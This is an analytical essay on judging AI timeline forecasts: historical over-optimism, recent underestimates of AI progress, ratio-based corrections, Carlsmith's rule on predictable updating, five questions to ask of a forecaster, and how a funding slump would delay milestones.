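The first premise holds for the first boom, when predicted events typically took about four times as long as forecast, but it is weaker after that. Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier failures. If so, experts have long made some of the correction themselves, which undermines the third premise.

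Muehlhauser set out to learn whether past hype is a reason to adjust expert opinion today, but found the collected forecasts too skewed to support strong conclusions. His colleague Holden Karnofsky drew on this work in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky would discount researchers' claims somewhat, because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history of forecasts gave little additional reason to do so. He saw good evidence of only one period of overestimation, and thought even those forecasts may have been rational when researchers made them.

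Popular versions of the argument use much worse samples. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true. It also presents the disputed *Life* quotation as Marvin Minsky's own words. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does count successes, and by September four of its five settled predictions had missed. But it collects the "loudest" public predictions, so its results give more reason to distrust outspoken forecasters than experts who answer surveys. Scoring each prediction as a hit or a miss also hides excessive caution, since an event that happens ten years earlier than predicted counts as a hit.

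The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that treating current AI as an instance of AGI makes it seem much more advanced than it is. This year's mathematical proofs could easily encourage that mistake. His argument gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the field's past failures.

### The case for earlier dates

The opposite argument had reached the technology press by November. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year, because AI is speeding up research.

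Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest statement of the evidence in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated that progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected the best score on the FrontierMath test to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026.

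Researchers were even further off about open problems. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. OpenAI's system solved such a problem less than two years after the December 2024 survey. Yet AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up that survey's message about advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Researchers can evidently become more optimistic about AI in general while pushing back their forecast for a specific achievement that is only a few years away.

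The weakest assumption here is that these forecasts resemble the ones people want to correct. The surprises were mostly about tests and mathematics, while Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Test scores also don't settle when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still give a late date because they think the tests measure little of what matters. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

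Some forecasters have also already corrected their own errors. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also underrated small early gains. When scores grow by a steady proportion, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A reader who adjusts Todd's newer forecasts for these mistakes would be correcting for them twice.

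Whether a reader should move a forecast earlier or later also depends on who made it. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which implies that they have taken about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it forecast. The most aggressive forecasters therefore expected progress slightly too early, while most others expected it too late over the same months.

### Turning past errors into a correction

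A reader could try to combine both arguments by multiplying a forecast's horizon by a typical ratio of actual to predicted time. Herbert Simon's chess forecast took 40 years to come true instead of 10, a ratio of 4. In 2022, experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about eight years, but it took three, a ratio of about 0.4.

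The geometric mean is the right average for ratios, because an event that takes four times as long as forecast and one that takes a quarter as long should cancel out:

√(4 × 0.375) = 1.22

That is almost no correction, although the two ratios differ by a factor of more than ten. The median date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was 2050, or 24 years ahead, and the table applies both ratios to that forecast.

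| Correction | Ratio | Years from 2026 | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 0.375 | 9 | 2035 |
| None | 1 | 24 | 2050 |
| Geometric mean | 1.22 | 29 | 2055 |
| Simon's chess forecast | 4 | 96 | 2122 |

The corrected dates span 87 years. These two cases only illustrate the method. They are famous because they were so wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the bias of AI experts in general. Other cases give different answers. For example, replacing the Olympiad forecast with the 2023 survey's forecast for a long-standing mathematical problem gives ratios of 4 and 0.11, a geometric mean of 0.67, and a corrected date of 2042.

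Choosing the cases at random would not help much, because there are only two. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average ratio, based on the logarithms of 4 and 0.375, runs from less than one millionth to about four million. If ratios vary as widely as these two, it would take about 65 independent forecasts to estimate the average to within a factor of 1.5.

Both corrections would have badly misled a reader who used them in 2016. Simon's ratio moves that year's survey forecast for a good high-school essay from 2026 to 2056, but chatbots could write one by about 2023. The Go program AlphaGo arrived in a fifth of the time that two well-informed forecasters had expected. A reader who applied that ratio to Lyft's five-year forecast for driverless rides would have wrongly expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides by 2017.

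### When to make a future revision now

Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people grew more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even when they could have predicted the improvement. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who can foresee such a change of mind should make it in advance, because a consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they may hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

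Suppose an expert gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. The expert also sees a 50% chance that next year's models will be impressive enough to raise this to 60%, and otherwise expects to stay at 30%. The average of the later estimates is 45%:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

The expert should therefore say 45% now or reconsider how they would react to the new models.

This rule constrains the average change in a belief, so a change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly surer, but this is balanced by the small chance that their confidence will drop sharply.

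The rule also limits how likely an estimate is to grow. If there is a chance q that a probability p will rise to x times its present size, the average later estimate is at least q × x × p. That average must equal p, so q can't exceed 1/x. Someone who now says 10% should see at most a 50% chance of ever saying 20%. Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled the figure soon afterwards. Under the rule, he should have considered that increase unlikely when he made his first estimate. He thinks the first estimate was too low, and advises people not to stay near an old number just to be consistent.

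The rule applies to the probability that AI will arrive by a fixed year, not to median forecast dates, which can reasonably move later with each year that passes without human-level AI.

Correcting other people's forecasts takes more evidence. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for ways to control the speed of AI development. One signer, Stephanie Chan, wrote of being surprised "again and again" by the pace of progress despite repeatedly updating predictions. Chan probably should have updated further each time.

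A reader should not assume that a forecast will keep moving earlier because it has done so before. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median AGI forecast on the website Metaculus fell from 50 years away to 2033 as of February 2026. But the median had been 2031 in 2025, so it had most recently moved later. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in January Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, also moved his median later, from 2027 to 2034.

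A reader can use past errors to adjust a new forecast when similar people have answered similar questions several times, the forecast dates have passed, and the errors have consistently been in the same direction. Broad expert panels' forecasts of AI test scores come closest to meeting these conditions, since they were too low in 2021 and 2022 and again in the panel surveys of 2025 and 2026. A reader can reasonably raise such a panel's next forecast modestly. No comparable record exists for human-level AI, because none of the recent forecasts has reached its target date.

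### Five questions to ask about a forecast

Without a reliable numerical correction, a reader can still learn a good deal by asking five questions.

1. What exactly does the forecaster expect? A test score, a product and human-level AI are different events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich ended his latest annual report with the prediction "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will score it.
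2. Did someone sample the forecaster, or did the forecaster volunteer? Volunteers tend to give earlier dates, perhaps by a decade.
3. What does the forecaster gain from an early or late date? The answer matters most when the forecaster needs investors, customers or political support.
4. Does the forecast rest on recent trends? If so, it may assume that a temporary boom will last. The opposite error is possible too. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that researchers might project past progress without allowing for the money and people then pouring into the field.
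5. How did similar questions turn out? Similar means the same kind of event and roughly the same horizon. Open Philanthropy adds that a record means little without a baseline, because anyone can score well by making easy forecasts. Benaich judged two of his ten previous predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, but it's hard to call that good or bad without knowing how a simple rule would have done.

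*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of forecasts from 2026, lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as giving AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, but warns that definitions vary between forecasters. Hassabis volunteered the estimate, and an early date helps a laboratory attract money and staff. According to Chan, he has also publicly supported being able to slow AI down, and an early date strengthens that case too. A forecast only four years ahead probably also assumes that heavy investment will continue.

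In the most relevant past results, Todd found that developments took one to three times as long as company leaders predicted. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and applying Todd's range moves that date to somewhere between 2030 and 2038. The later end is a guess, because Todd's rule came from predictions about the next few months. Even without a correction, Hassabis left a 50% chance that AGI would arrive after 2030 or never, so its absence in 2031 would not prove him wrong.

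The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 needs a different adjustment because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so without the assumption the forecast becomes roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The Institute chose the panellists, and a single member gains little from shifting the panel's median. They also don't seem to be projecting recent trends, because their forecasts for software tasks imply a sharp slowdown. Their forecasts that have come due have mostly been too cautious. Todd reports that most forecasters on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Members also disagreed widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a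 Millennium problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. AI did this about a year after the survey.

This record supports raising the probability for the near dates somewhat, perhaps from 20% to 30% by 2039, although no data show how large the change should be. There is less reason to change the later dates, which depend on cost and on performance in every non-physical occupation. The panel and Hassabis still disagree after both adjustments, partly because they may mean different things by AGI.

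### If funding falls while AI keeps improving

One objection is that the boom could end for reasons unrelated to the technology. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Other headlines on the same news site in November described a sell-off in technology shares. If investment fell while AI systems kept improving, forecasts that assume continued investment would give dates that are too early, and pessimism might then lead experts to give new dates that are too late.

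AI capabilities have improved before while funding fell. During the AI winter of the 1990s, neural networks were in commercial use reading cheques, and computers kept getting faster. A funding slump slows progress but doesn't undo it, because the trained systems and published methods remain.

Suppose the effective computing power behind the best AI systems grows fourfold a year, with one doubling coming from higher spending and the other from better chips and methods. If spending stops growing, effective computing power still doubles every year and takes twice as long to reach any given level. Growth would stop only if spending halved every year.

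If capabilities followed computing power, a ten-year slump of this kind starting now would delay a milestone forecast for 2030 to 2034, and one forecast for 2050 to 2055. The delay is larger relative to the time remaining for the earlier milestone, because the slump would cover that whole period. Forecasts of sales, hiring and new data centres would miss sooner and by a wider margin.

Slumps are also hard to predict. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021 that an AI winter would soon follow if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The argument relied on an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in training doubled every 3.4 months, a rate at which training a single system would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. The actual doubling time was roughly six to ten months, so computing power grew about two- to fourfold a year instead of elevenfold, and the boom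 continued.

If a slump does come, it helps to ask newly pessimistic experts whether the remaining technical work looks harder than before or only less well funded. If only the funding has changed, the forecast should move by about as much as the lost money slows the work, and it should move back if the money returns.
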